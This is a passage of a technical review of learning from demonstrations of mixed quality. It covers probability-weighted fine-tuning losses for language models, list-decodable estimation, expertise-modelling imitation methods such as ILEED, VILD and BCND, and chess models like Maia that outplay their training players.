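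Model size also mattered. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions with each loss, then compared the answers head to head. Answers from the models trained with the loss 1 − π won 41% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. They used a learning rate 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, so size may not be the only cause.

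In mathematics, the simpler rule of ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 during SFT worked almost as well as the loss 1 − π. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 32.0% with this rule, 32.8% with the loss 1 − π and 17.0% with plain SFT. Training only on the most probable 10% of tokens improved the results further. The model presumably already predicted those tokens with near certainty and had little to learn from them, so this kind of fine-tuning seems mostly to bring out abilities that the model already has.

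Li, Qiu and colleagues also tested noisy labels on multiple-choice science questions. With clean labels, Qwen2.5-14B reached 95.0% accuracy with SFT and 93.4% with the loss 1 − π. With what they describe as small label perturbations, accuracy fell to 27.0% with SFT but only to 91.6% with the loss 1 − π. This is the clearest evidence that a strong prior can protect a model from bad labels. But 27% is close to chance on four-option questions, and a small amount of random mislabelling would not normally do so much damage. The corruption may have been systematic, or SFT may have failed for another reason.

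Their theorem also depends on label noise. It compares how fast the two losses improve accuracy at the very start of training, under simplifying assumptions about the network. For a weak model that gives every token the same probability, SFT improves accuracy faster. For a strong model, the loss 1 − π is faster only if the error rate in the labels is high enough, and SFT is faster if the labels are clean.

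### Drift and an anchor

DFT's weights change as the model trains, which can create a feedback loop. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how responses with a high probability receive more weight, which makes them more probable and increases their weight again. The model trains on a shrinking part of the data and drifts from its pretrained state. In the paper's medical experiments, the KL divergence from the pretrained model grew much larger with DFT than with the paper's own method.

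Their remedy, ASFT, adds a penalty to the DFT loss:

L_ASFT = L_DFT + λ · E_s [ KL(π_base(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s)) ]

Here π_base is a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and λ was 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty's gradient on each token's logit is λ(π_θ − π_base). If DFT drives the probability of a correct technical term from 1% down to 0.01%, DFT's own gradient becomes almost zero, but the penalty still pulls the probability back towards 1%. The penalty does not pull it above 1%, so anything the pretrained model did not know must still come from the demonstrations.

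Zhu, Su and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the average accuracies were 31.4% and 12.6%:

| Method | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 examples | Mathematics, 10,000 examples | Mathematics, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.4% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| SFT with the penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% | 16.8% | 19.2% |
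| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

With 10,000 medical examples, DFT ended below the untrained model. (Its accuracy was even lower in another comparison in the same paper, at 26.0%.) With 100,000 examples, it overtook SFT. Drift alone would not explain this recovery, because the longer run gave the model more time to drift. Slow learning fits better, since ten times as many training steps give unfamiliar answers time to gain weight. In mathematics, DFT's accuracy fell slightly with more data, which is consistent with drift.

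ASFT did best in all four columns, but with 30,000 mathematics examples it scored 27.2%, below DFT's 27.7%. Adding the penalty to SFT did not help, so ASFT's advantage comes from combining the penalty with the weights. On code, LLaMA-2-7B scored 20.3% before training, 26.4% after SFT, 19.8% after DFT and 27.0% after ASFT. Zhu, Su and colleagues acknowledge that ASFT still relies on the base model's existing knowledge.

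Keeping the frozen copy in ASFT raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by about 24%. A version that trains only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, used 41 gigabytes of memory and scored 39.5% on the medical questions.

### A threshold for confident tokens

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, keep the DFT weight only for tokens below a threshold τ:

C(π) = π if π < τ, and 1 if π ≥ τ

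Tokens above the threshold have the same gradient as in SFT. Gan and colleagues want to limit extreme updates without making the model learn new knowledge more slowly. In their tests, accuracy rose until τ was about 0.7 and then fell.

At that setting, the rule differs little from DFT. A technical term that the model gives a probability of 1% still has a weight of 0.01. Only tokens with a probability of 70% or more gain weight, by a factor of at most 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. So the rule doesn't speed up learning of the unfamiliar tokens that DFT learns slowly.

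The full GFT method also samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward and trains more on the better ones. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the threshold rule without this part scored 63.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 60.7% for SFT and 70.5% for full GFT. DFT scored 64.4% in the same paper, so the threshold rule showed no visible advantage over DFT, and most of GFT's gain over SFT depended on rewards.

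These figures also show how much DFT's advantage depends on the baseline. Wu, Zhou and colleagues reported 43.8% for SFT and 64.9% for DFT with the same model on a 500-problem subset of MATH. DFT did about equally well in both papers, but SFT scored 17 points higher in the later one, which reduced the gap from 21 points to less than 4. Differences in prompts, sampling or training could explain the discrepancy.

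DFT can also do worse than SFT in mathematics. Gan and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. SFT lowered its score on five of six benchmarks, and DFT scored lower than SFT on five of six. On AMC competition problems, for example, the score fell from 23.8% to 19.5% with SFT and to 14.2% with DFT. The rule therefore does not always help, even in a domain that is common in pretraining.

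### Noise, new information or confidence

Li, He and colleagues explain that a demonstrated token can have a low probability for at least two reasons. The model may be uncertain, in which case it can learn from the token. Or it may assign a high probability to a good alternative, in which case the demonstrated token may be a mistake or just a different wording. DFT's weight depends only on the token's probability, so a valuable token and a mistaken one get the same weight if both have a probability of 1%.

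Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, offers a way to separate the two cases. EAFT, another method in their comparison, weights each token by the entropy of the model's prediction. Demonstrated tokens keep a high weight where the model is uncertain and lose it where the model confidently prefers something else. Li, He and colleagues trained several such methods with LoRA adapters. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 22.0% in mathematics and 39.7% in code before training, were:

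| Method | Weight on a token with probability π | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 20.0% | 45.7% |
| DFT | π | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| ProFit | 1 above a threshold, otherwise 0 | 32.7% | 44.2% |
| TALR | a power of π, with a minimum | 33.9% | 40.7% |
| EAFT | entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 19.8% | 42.1% |

In mathematics, the three methods that reduce the weight of all improbable tokens gained between 12 and 15 points over SFT, while EAFT gained nothing. The benefit seems to come mainly from positions where the model is uncertain, where DFT leads it to commit to one continuation. EAFT should have shared the benefit if it came mainly from ignoring demonstrations that conflict with a confident model. On code, SFT improved the same model more than any of the weighted methods did. The two Qwen2.5-Math models showed the same split between EAFT and the other methods in mathematics,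 but on code DFT scored 2.6 points above SFT with the smaller model and 1.0 below it with the larger.

Li, He and colleagues' own method, SCALE, gives further reason to think that confidence matters. After ordinary SFT with LoRA, they froze the model and added small gates that strengthen, weaken or reverse the adapters' effects. They trained the gates only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. This raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.5% to 37.8%, above DFT's 32.8%. Training the gates to predict the demonstrated tokens instead gave only 16.2%. They chose the gates' allowed range by its results on the test benchmarks, which inflates the best score, but even the narrowest range beat SFT in mathematics.

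Li, He and colleagues also note that DFT, like every rule that uses non-negative weights, can weaken the push towards a bad token but can't push the model away from it. If a bad demonstration agrees with pretraining, DFT gives it nearly full weight.

Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest checking the average probability of the demonstrated tokens before choosing a loss. They recommend SFT where the model's probabilities are close to uninformative, and warn that a model can be confident and wrong. An average near 0.8 can also hide the few unfamiliar tokens that make a demonstration worth learning from. A developer could train with both losses and compare the results on held-out tasks with known answers, but those answers are information about quality.

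## Why demonstrations alone cannot show which behaviour is skilled

Suppose 60% of the demonstrations in a dataset follow policy X and 40% follow policy Y. The recordings would be the same whether X is the expert, with an expert share of 60%, or Y is the expert, with a share of 40%.

A learning algorithm turns a dataset into a policy. The dataset is the same whether X or Y is the expert, so the algorithm returns X with the same probability q in either case. It is right with probability q if X is the expert and at most 1 − q if Y is, so no algorithm can guarantee better than a coin toss in both cases. More recordings do not help, and neither does a simulator without rewards, because it shows where actions lead but not whether the outcome is good.

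In the 60/40 state, the recordings also fit a single expert who deliberately chooses A 60% of the time. Even if we know that the expert share in this state is 60%, the expert could choose A anywhere between a third of the time and always. An expert policy fits the data as long as its contribution, α(s)π_E(a|s), does not exceed the observed frequency p_D(a|s) for any action.

Every label-free method needs an added assumption to choose which behaviour to treat as skilled, and the recordings alone cannot confirm that the choice is correct.

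### A short list instead of one answer

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a learner can achieve when most of its data is unreliable. A fraction α of the data points comes from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including points that an adversary chose after seeing the good ones. At α = 1/2, the bad data could be a shifted copy of the good data, and no method could identify which set is real.

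They therefore use a weaker goal, list-decodable learning, in which the learner returns a short list of candidates and at least one must be close to the truth. For the mean of a distribution whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, a list of about 1/α candidates is enough for one of them to lie within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. If α is at least 0.51, a single candidate is enough.

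The list can be short because few separate groups can each make up a fraction α of the data. There is room for two groups at α = 0.4 and for ten at α = 0.1. The algorithm finds them in three steps:

1. Fit a separate estimate to each data point, while keeping all the estimates inside a small ellipse.
2. Remove the points that distort the ellipse, and fit again.
3. Cluster the estimates, repeat the procedure within each cluster, and return one candidate per cluster.

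Bad points that resemble the good ones do little harm, and those that strongly affect the result look different enough to remove or put in their own cluster.

A small amount of trusted data can then be used to select the right candidate. Choosing among m candidates takes about log m verified points, because the chance that a particular wrong candidate fits the points better than the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of points. Charikar and colleagues show that one verified point is enough in some problems.

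Short lists give only rough candidates. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked how much longer the list must be to contain an accurate one. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the list needs about

L = exp( constant × log²(1/α) / δ² )

candidates to include one within a distance δ of the true mean. About log L/δ² trusted points then suffice to find it. Halving δ multiplies that number by 16, but it does not depend on the number of dimensions. Without the untrusted data, the number of trusted points would have to grow in proportion to the dimension.

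### What carries over to imitation

The impossibility result applies directly here, and so does the idea of splitting the task into two steps. The learner can use unlabelled demonstrations to narrow the choice to a few behaviours, then use a small amount of information about quality to pick one.

In *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020) trained InfoGAIL, a variant of GAIL, on demonstrators of mixed skill. InfoGAIL's policy has an extra input, the context, and different contexts can produce different behaviours. On a simple pendulum task, some contexts gave good policies and others poor ones, but identifying the good ones required the true reward. On larger locomotion tasks, all the contexts performed about equally, so choosing among them would not have helped.

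The numerical guarantees do not carry over to neural network policies. The theorem behind the short list assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, and the loss of a neural network policy lacks these properties. The theory also bounds the error in a parameter or a loss, but even a small error in a policy can lead a robot into unfamiliar states and eliminate most of its return.

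The general bound is almost uninformative even for simple classifiers, which are closer to discrete-action imitation than mean estimation is. Charikar and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss. Their bound on the excess loss is of order 1/√α, which is at least 1, but a classifier that ignores its input has a loss of only 0.69.

People can also be skilled at one part of a task and not at another. Suppose a task has ten forks, and at each one 40% of the demonstrators independently choose the skilled route. Only about one demonstration in 9,500 is skilled throughout. If the learner treats whole demonstrations as data points, α is about 0.0001 and the list needs thousands of candidates. The learner could instead treat each fork separately, but it would then need a separate piece of information for each one. The list can be short only if the choices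 at different forks are linked, for example because each demonstrator is equally skilled everywhere.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Methods now in use rely on at least five properties of skilled behaviour:

| Tie-breaker | What the method assumes | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The skilled behaviour is the most common | Most operators share a slow habit |
| Low variance | Skilled people stay closer to the best action | A novice repeats one mistake precisely |
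| Differences between known demonstrators | Unskilled people act more randomly | Most demonstrators make the same mistake |
| Low spectral power | Skilled motion is smooth | A smooth movement misses the object |
| Coordination | Skilled movement combines a few simple patterns | The robot hardly moves |

Sojib and colleagues state that GiB assumes good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, and that the model will probably learn the wrong behaviour if they don't. GiB keeps the demonstrations whose actions, paths and end points agree with the others, then discards the subtasks that deviate most from the demonstrations it kept. The lay users in the study made so many errors that policies trained on their recordings often had a 0% success rate. For the simulated tests, Sojib and colleagues added expert recordings, which made up 57–67% of each dataset.

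*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) treats low variance as a sign of skill. It models each demonstrator as intending the optimal action but executing it with Gaussian noise. It estimates each demonstrator's noise variance while learning a reward function, and trains a policy on that reward in a simulator. With ten simulated demonstrators on HalfCheetah, VILD reached a return of 4,559, compared with 551 for GAIL. VILD also samples low-variance demonstrators more often during training. Without that step its return was 1,848, which means much of the gain came from favouring those demonstrators.

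The 2020 version of the paper includes a test with non-Gaussian noise. Tangkaratt and colleagues perturbed the parameters of a good controller for the LunarLander task, and VILD still learned a good policy. But the less skilled demonstrators had larger perturbations, so noise still indicated low skill.

VILD's noise model can mistake a bad demonstrator for the expert when the bad demonstrator is more consistent. In the earlier example, expert actions are spread widely around +1 and bad actions are clustered tightly around −1. If each cluster comes from one known demonstrator and the model is fitted with a single target action, a target near −1 makes the bad demonstrator look precise and the expert look very noisy. This explanation has a higher likelihood than a target near +1 once the bad demonstrator supplies about 32% of the data. With own-likelihood weighting, the threshold was 17% for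 a flexible policy and 44% for a single Gaussian.

**Differences between known demonstrators.** Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present ILEED, which needs to know who recorded each demonstration but not how skilled anyone is. For discrete actions, it models demonstrator i as

πᵢ(a|s) = eᵢ(s) π\*(a|s) + [1 − eᵢ(s)] / |A|

where eᵢ(s) is the demonstrator's expertise in state s, between 0 and 1, and π\* is the optimal policy. ILEED fits both by maximum likelihood. For continuous actions, lower expertise means a wider spread around the same centres.

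If the method is told who recorded each demonstration, it can use a person's behaviour in some states to weight their demonstrations in others. Someone who acts at random in easy states then has less influence in hard ones too. In a grid game with moving obstacles, one of ten demonstrators followed a good policy 99% of the time and the other nine only 1% of the time. ILEED scored 0.91 and BC 0.18. But BC scored only 0.63 even when all ten followed the good policy 99% of the time, so bad demonstrations do not explain the whole gap.

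The gain was smaller with human operators. On robomimic's nut task, ILEED averaged a 66.4% success rate over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for BC with a recurrent network. When trained on all the operators' demonstrations, both succeeded 78.0% of the time.

Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that the best fit may not be unique. If everyone chooses A 60% of the time and B otherwise, π\* could be that same mixture with full expertise, or it could be "always A" with an expertise of 0.2, since 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. They prove that the optimal policy can be recovered under further conditions, including that the learner already knows which skills each state requires.

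When the errors are systematic, ILEED can end up following the majority. Suppose four of ten demonstrators always make the skilled choice A and six always choose B. The model fits best when it treats the six as perfect experts and the other four as choosing at random, which gives an average log-likelihood of 0.4 × log 0.5 = −0.28. Correctly treating the four as the experts and the six as random gives 0.6 × log 0.5 = −0.42, so ILEED would learn to choose B.

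ILEED also did badly in the comparison by Pan and colleagues, where all the errors came from one early training checkpoint. At an average expert share of 50%, its return on Ant was 1,428, close to the checkpoint's 1,266. The assumption about errors may not be the only cause, because ILEED also learns without a simulator, so it cannot practise recovering from its own mistakes.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* ranks demonstrations by the spectral power of the path of the robot's hand. A Fourier transform splits the path into slow and fast oscillations, and demonstrations with lower total power rank as better. Over eight combinations of dataset, task and input type, discarding the worse-ranked half of the demonstrations raised average success from 58% to 74%. Discarding demonstrations by the operators' known skill grades raised it to 72%.

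The method also helped when five older adults taught a pretrained robot model, π0.5, to open a microwave. Fine-tuning on all of a participant's demonstrations gave an average success rate of 15%, and removing the worst 40% first raised it to 38%. According to the paper, smooth but unsuccessful demonstrations can still pass the filter.

The score probably does not measure smoothness, because it sums the power over all frequencies. By Parseval's theorem, that sum depends on how far the recorded positions are from the coordinate origin but not on their order, so a jerky path and a smooth one through the same positions get the same score. If the hand stays at a roughly constant distance from the origin, the score grows with the square of the number of time steps. The worse robomimic operators studied by Guo and colleagues took 1.93 times as long as the better ones, which would make their scores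 about 3.7 times as high. The score may therefore work mainly by removing long demonstrations. The paper compares it with path length and jerk, but not with duration.

**Coordination.** Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, draw on evidence from neuroscience that skilled movements combine a small number of joint patterns. They measure how well a few patterns explain each short stretch of a demonstration, and turn the result into a reward for offline reinforcement learning. They report that this reward correlates strongly with the true one. A motionless robot would score very well, so they add a term that rewards variation in the states and actions. The designer has to choose this term's weight to suit how much movement the task needs.

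### How few labels are enough

Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, uses demonstrator identities, a few expert answers, and practice in a simulator. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same expert and non-expert policies, but with different expert shares αᵢ.

A classifier learns to predict who recorded each pair. If one demonstrator has an expert share of 90% and another 10%, and both recorded the same number of pairs, the first recorded nine in ten of the expert pairs. The method alternates between sorting the pairs into two groups based on such differences and re-estimating each demonstrator's expert share, αᵢ. With six demonstrators whose expert shares ranged from 10% to 90%, its estimates on Ant were off by less than 0.001 on average.

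This still leaves one ambiguity. Swapping the two policies and replacing every αᵢ by 1 − αᵢ gives the same data, so the two groups may have the wrong names. The list has two entries, and one correct answer from an expert about one pair is enough to choose between them. Pan and colleagues varied the number of pairs they asked about. The table gives the mean returns on Ant over five seeds:

| Pairs checked by an expert | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
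|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert shares from 10% to 90% | 5,434 | 5,655 | 6,085 | 5,981 | 5,882 |
| Expert shares from 5% to 15% | 5,810 | 6,011 | 5,932 | 5,944 | 6,131 |

With a single checked pair, the learner's return was much closer to the expert's 6,766 than to the non-expert's 1,266. The lower return for one pair in the first row probably has another cause, because the sorting was already 99.9% correct and the answers only name the groups.

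Extra answers reduce the risk of giving the groups the wrong names when the sorting is less accurate. In one run of the harder test, about 10% of the pairs were in the wrong group before practice in the simulator began. The groups would then get the wrong names about 10% of the time if the choice relied on a single random pair, but less than 1% of the time if it relied on a majority of five.

Practice in the simulator matters too. The method treats the learner's own early behaviour as unskilled, much as RIL-Co does, and keeps revising which demonstrated pairs count as expert. Without these revisions, the return in the harder test fell from 5,932 to 3,316.

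One answer is enough only because the model links all the choices in the task. If one demonstrator is better at the first half of a task and another at the second half, a group of pairs can be skilled in one half and unskilled in the other, and swapping the groups' names cannot correct that. ILEED allows expertise to vary between states. Beliaev and colleagues tested it with three demonstrators, each skilled in one of three grid games and acting almost at random in the other two. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator, but this success again depended on the errors being random.

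LEOS-IL also used information about quality beyond the checked pairs. During practice, it treats a fixed fraction of the demonstrated pairs as expert, and Pan and colleagues set this fraction to the true expert share. When the true share was 10%, setting the fraction to 15% instead cut the return on Ant from 5,932 to 3,663, and setting it to 20% cut the return to 1,757. Setting it to 5% gave 5,888, so guessing low is safer than guessing high when the share is unknown. To estimate a 10% share with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, an expert would have to check about 140 randomly chosen pairs, many more than are needed to name the groups.

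## When a frequent but mediocre behaviour is amplified

Own-likelihood weighting amplifies whichever action is most common in a state. This can go wrong in at least four situations, and in three of them experts supply most of the data. The table gives an example state for each situation, assuming a flexible policy. Plain BC copies the demonstrated frequencies, and five rounds of BCND raise them to the fifth power.

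| Situation | Demonstrated actions in the state | Skilled behaviour after plain BC | After five rounds of BCND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts split among good actions | Three good actions at 20% each, one mediocre action at 40% | 60% | 9% |
| Experts are a minority in this state | Skilled 32%, mediocre 68% | 32% | 2% |
| Demonstrators share a mistake | Correct 40%, the same mistake 60% | 40% | 12% |
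| An essential action is rare | Close the gripper 20%, wait 80% | 20% | 0.1% |

### Experts who split their vote

In the first row, the probability of the mediocre action rises from 40% to 57% in the second round, 73% in the third and 91% in the fifth. With k equally common good actions and a single mediocre one, the good actions are amplified only if experts supply more than k/(k + 1) of the data, which is 75% for three good actions and 91% for ten.

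The number of competing actions depends partly on how the designer records them. If steering is recorded in finer steps, experts' slightly different angles fall into separate categories, while a mediocre habit that people repeat exactly stays in one. The same can happen in language model fine-tuning, where several good ways to begin an answer each compete with one stock phrase.

Plain BC still chooses a good action six times in ten here if the robot samples from its policy. If the robot always takes its most probable action, it chooses the mediocre one under either method.

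### A local minority of experts

Experts supply 70% of all pairs in the second example, but non-experts visit this particular state five times as often. The local expert share is therefore

α(s) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 5) ≈ 0.32

Non-experts become the majority in any state that they visit more than 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as often as experts do.

Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, expect BCND to fail on human data for this reason, and they report experiments in which it does. A clumsy operator may return to the same state repeatedly, until the wrong actions there outnumber the right ones. They collected 1,200 demonstrations, mostly from 15 people with no experience of robotics, who steered a simulated or real robot arm with a phone. In one common kind of error, the operator struggled with the controls and wandered into irrelevant states before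 completing the task. Such a demonstration would count as good if it were judged only by whether the attempt succeeded.

Suppose 70 experts each grasp an object at the first attempt, while 30 novices each miss four times before they succeed. In the state just before the grasp, the dataset contains 100 correct actions and 120 wrong ones, so the correct action makes up 45% of the total. Five rounds of BCND lower that share to 29%.

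Giving each demonstration the same total weight can fix the problem in this example. Sojib and Begum do this in their own method, BED, which averages the error over a whole demonstration before weighting it. If the novices' recordings last twice as long, close to the ratio that Guo and colleagues measured on robomimic, each of their actions counts half as much. The correct action's share then rises to 85/145 = 59%, and five rounds would raise it to 85%. BED also learns which demonstrations to discard, but this assumes that most demonstrations are correct and that the correct ones resemble each other.

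An expert minority in a state does less harm if the learner rarely reaches that state. Suppose the state with α(s) = 0.32 follows a slip, which experts make 10% of the time and non-experts 50%, and that experts always recover while non-experts never do. A robot trained with plain BC matches the demonstrations' overall slip rate of 22% and fails in 15% of attempts. Five rounds of BCND make recovery after a slip much less likely, but they also cut the slip rate to 0.2%, so the robot almost never needs to recover.

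The balance changes if something other than the robot's own slip, such as a push, puts the robot in that state. It then fails 98% of the time after five rounds of BCND, compared with 68% after plain BC. The grasp example is worse, because every attempt has to pass through the state where the novices' action is more common than the experts'.

### A mistake that everyone makes

In the third example, no demonstrator is strictly an expert. Each chooses correctly 40% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake. Reweighting would remove the errors if they were scattered over many actions. But if one mistake accounts for more than two thirds of the errors, reweighting favors it because it is more common than the correct action.

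Adding demonstrators does not help when they tend to make the same mistake. If each person is right 40% of the time and otherwise makes the same error, a majority vote of 11 people is right 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 people only 2% of the time.

Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn the right answer if people mostly write about what they know. In a second simulation, they gave each demonstrator a few areas of expertise and varied how strictly people kept to them. A person who gets a fraction s of the facts in an area right writes down a fact from that area with probability

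r·s + (1 − r)

where r is between 0 and 1. With r = 1, people never write about areas in which they know nothing. Abreu and colleagues tested values of r from 0.8 to 1. Even when each person knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough demonstrators, and accuracy rose with r.

However, the description of this simulation suggests that it still drew each demonstrator's errors separately, so it did not include a shared misconception. Suppose 5 of 100 people know a fact and the other 95 all believe the same falsehood. At r = 0.9, the experts write the fact 5 times for every 9.5 times that the others write the falsehood. The fact becomes more common than the falsehood only when r exceeds about 0.947.

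Robot demonstrations usually lack this advantage. Someone who doesn't know law can avoid writing about it, but an operator who is bad at grasping still has to grasp the object, and will probably spend longer trying than an expert would.

### An essential action that is rare

In the fourth example, every demonstrator may be an expert. Suppose an operator holds the gripper still around an object for four time steps and closes it on the fifth. If the recorded state contains only positions, all five steps look the same, so the recorded action for that state is "wait" 80% of the time and "close" 20%.

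A robot that samples its actions from a BC policy closes the gripper after five steps on average, which takes a quarter of a second at Sojib and Begum's recording rate of 20 steps per second. After five rounds of BCND, the probability of closing is 1/1,025 per step, so the average wait is 51 seconds. Demonstrations of the Can task in robomimic last 209 steps on average, and the robot would close its gripper within that time in only 18% of attempts.

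Quality labels would not solve this problem, because the waiting is part of skilled behaviour, but giving the policy more information about the state might. If the policy's input includes the last five states, it can detect that the gripper has been still for four steps, after which closing is the usual action. If operators wait for varying lengths of time, the recent states are a less reliable guide to when the gripper should close.

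### Chess models that beat their players

When demonstrators' errors are independent and scattered, the most common action can be better than any single demonstrator's choices. Chess is a good test of this because websites have recorded huge numbers of games and rated the players.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict the moves of human players on the chess website Lichess. Each was trained on players in a different 100-point rating range, from 1100 to 1900. Unlike most chess programs, Maia does not search through possible continuations. Each network best predicted the moves of players rated near those it was trained on.

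The Maia versions also played better than the players they imitated. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They do not say how many rating points this averaging adds.

A committee's vote keeps the mistakes that its members share. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia's most probable move is that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. Anderson and colleagues also show a tempting but wrong pawn move that the lower-rated versions of Maia predict and that the versions stop predicting at a rating of about 1500. A vote among weaker players would choose this move, however many took part.

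Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the sampling temperature. At a temperature close to zero, two of their three models outperformed the players they were trained on, but the one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not. The training games came from a collection of about one billion games. The training data contained only the text of the moves, without the board or the rules.

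For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, they used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate moves in 100 games:

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning after the move | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The gain averaged 2.15 percentage points but varied widely between positions. The lower temperature changed little in most of them and improved the chance of winning by more than five points in a few. This fits the idea that a vote helps mainly by removing occasional blunders. But some of those blunders may have been the model's own, because imperfect training also leads it to play unlikely moves when it samples at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature removes those moves too, which could explain part of the improvement between temperatures, but not why the models beat the players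 they were trained on.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. As evidence, they found that players' moves in common positions had lower entropy in the datasets with higher rating limits. They could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Most positions after about move 16 occur just once, so the measurement misses much of the middle of the game.

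Whether the vote is right depends on whether the best action is also the most common, which diversity alone does not determine. The state with three good actions at 20% each and one mediocre action at 40% has an entropy of 1.92 bits, about twice the 0.97 bits of the 60/40 state. The vote picks the mediocre action in the first state and the skilled one in the second.

All three models ended up at about the same rating, but their size, 50 million parameters, probably wasn't what kept the 1500 model from playing better without seeing the board. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four networks of this size on the games of individual grandmasters. Three were the networks from Zhang and colleagues, and the fourth had trained on Lichess games without a rating limit. Versions based on the fourth played clearly better than the others, though the networks may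 also have differed in how they were trained.

Frisoni and colleagues, however, argue that training a single model on many players' games produces an average style and suppresses rare but effective moves, as in the first and fourth examples above. They instead train a separate network on each grandmaster's games, then combine five of these networks with a router that chooses among them according to the position. The combined model played better against Stockfish than any of the single-player networks, and better than models trained on pooled games.

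This supports keeping different styles apart, but the method requires knowing who played each game. The combined model also has more parameters than any single network, which may account for some of its advantage. The networks remained far weaker than the players they imitated, and averaging out errors helps little when a model cannot reproduce the players' skill. The grandmasters' ratings averaged 2,817, while the best single-player networks scored only about 60% of the available points against Stockfish's weakest setting.

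*Maia-3* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the latest Maia model, is still designed to predict human moves across skill levels rather than to find the best moves.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading comprehension questions. This shows that sharpening can help, but they did not test whether the models surpassed the people who wrote their training data.

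### Tests where poor behaviour dominates

Xu and colleagues tested BCND as a baseline for their own discriminator-weighted method, DWBC, on harder data than chess games, where players of any rating at least try to win. They used simulated-robot data from D4RL, a public collection of datasets, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

In the "mixed" datasets, the demonstrations varied widely in quality. Xu and colleagues called the best 5% good and moved some of these to a small trusted set for DWBC. In "mixed-2", half of the good demonstrations went to the trusted set. The "expert and random" datasets combined ten expert demonstrations with 1,000 from a random policy. In the version shown here, nine of the ten stayed with the random ones. The scores are averages over five seeds:

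| Robot | Mixed-2: plain BC | Mixed-2: BCND | Expert and random: plain BC | Expert and random: BCND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 35.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 36.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Walker2d | 32.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ant | 76.1 | 29.3 | 31.7 | 27.4 |

Across all 36 datasets, which also included robot-hand tasks, BCND scored lower than plain BC on 27, the same on eight and higher on one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the large majority of low-quality data.

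The count overstates the evidence, because both methods scored close to zero on many of the datasets, where a small difference means little. The mixed datasets are more informative, and BCND lost on all twelve. But each robot's three mixed datasets contain the same demonstrations, divided differently between the trusted set and the rest. If BCND trained on all the demonstrations, as the paper's description suggests, the twelve comparisons amount to only four separate tests of it.

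A plausible cause is that most of the data showed the wrong behaviour. In Hopper's mixed-2 dataset, only 51 of the 1,989 demonstrations outside the trusted set (2.6%) were good. These were longer than average, so they supplied about 11% of the state-action pairs. But every demonstration begins near the same position, so their share of the pairs near the start was probably closer to 2.6%.

The Hopper dataset of expert and random demonstrations shows the same effect more clearly. The nine expert demonstrations supplied 29% of the state-action pairs, because the expert kept hopping for 1,000 steps while the random policy fell after about 22. But at the start of an episode, the expert share was below 1%, because there were 1,000 random demonstrations. A learner that copies the random actions there falls before it reaches the states where most of the data comes from the expert. Plain BC and BCND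 both failed on this dataset.

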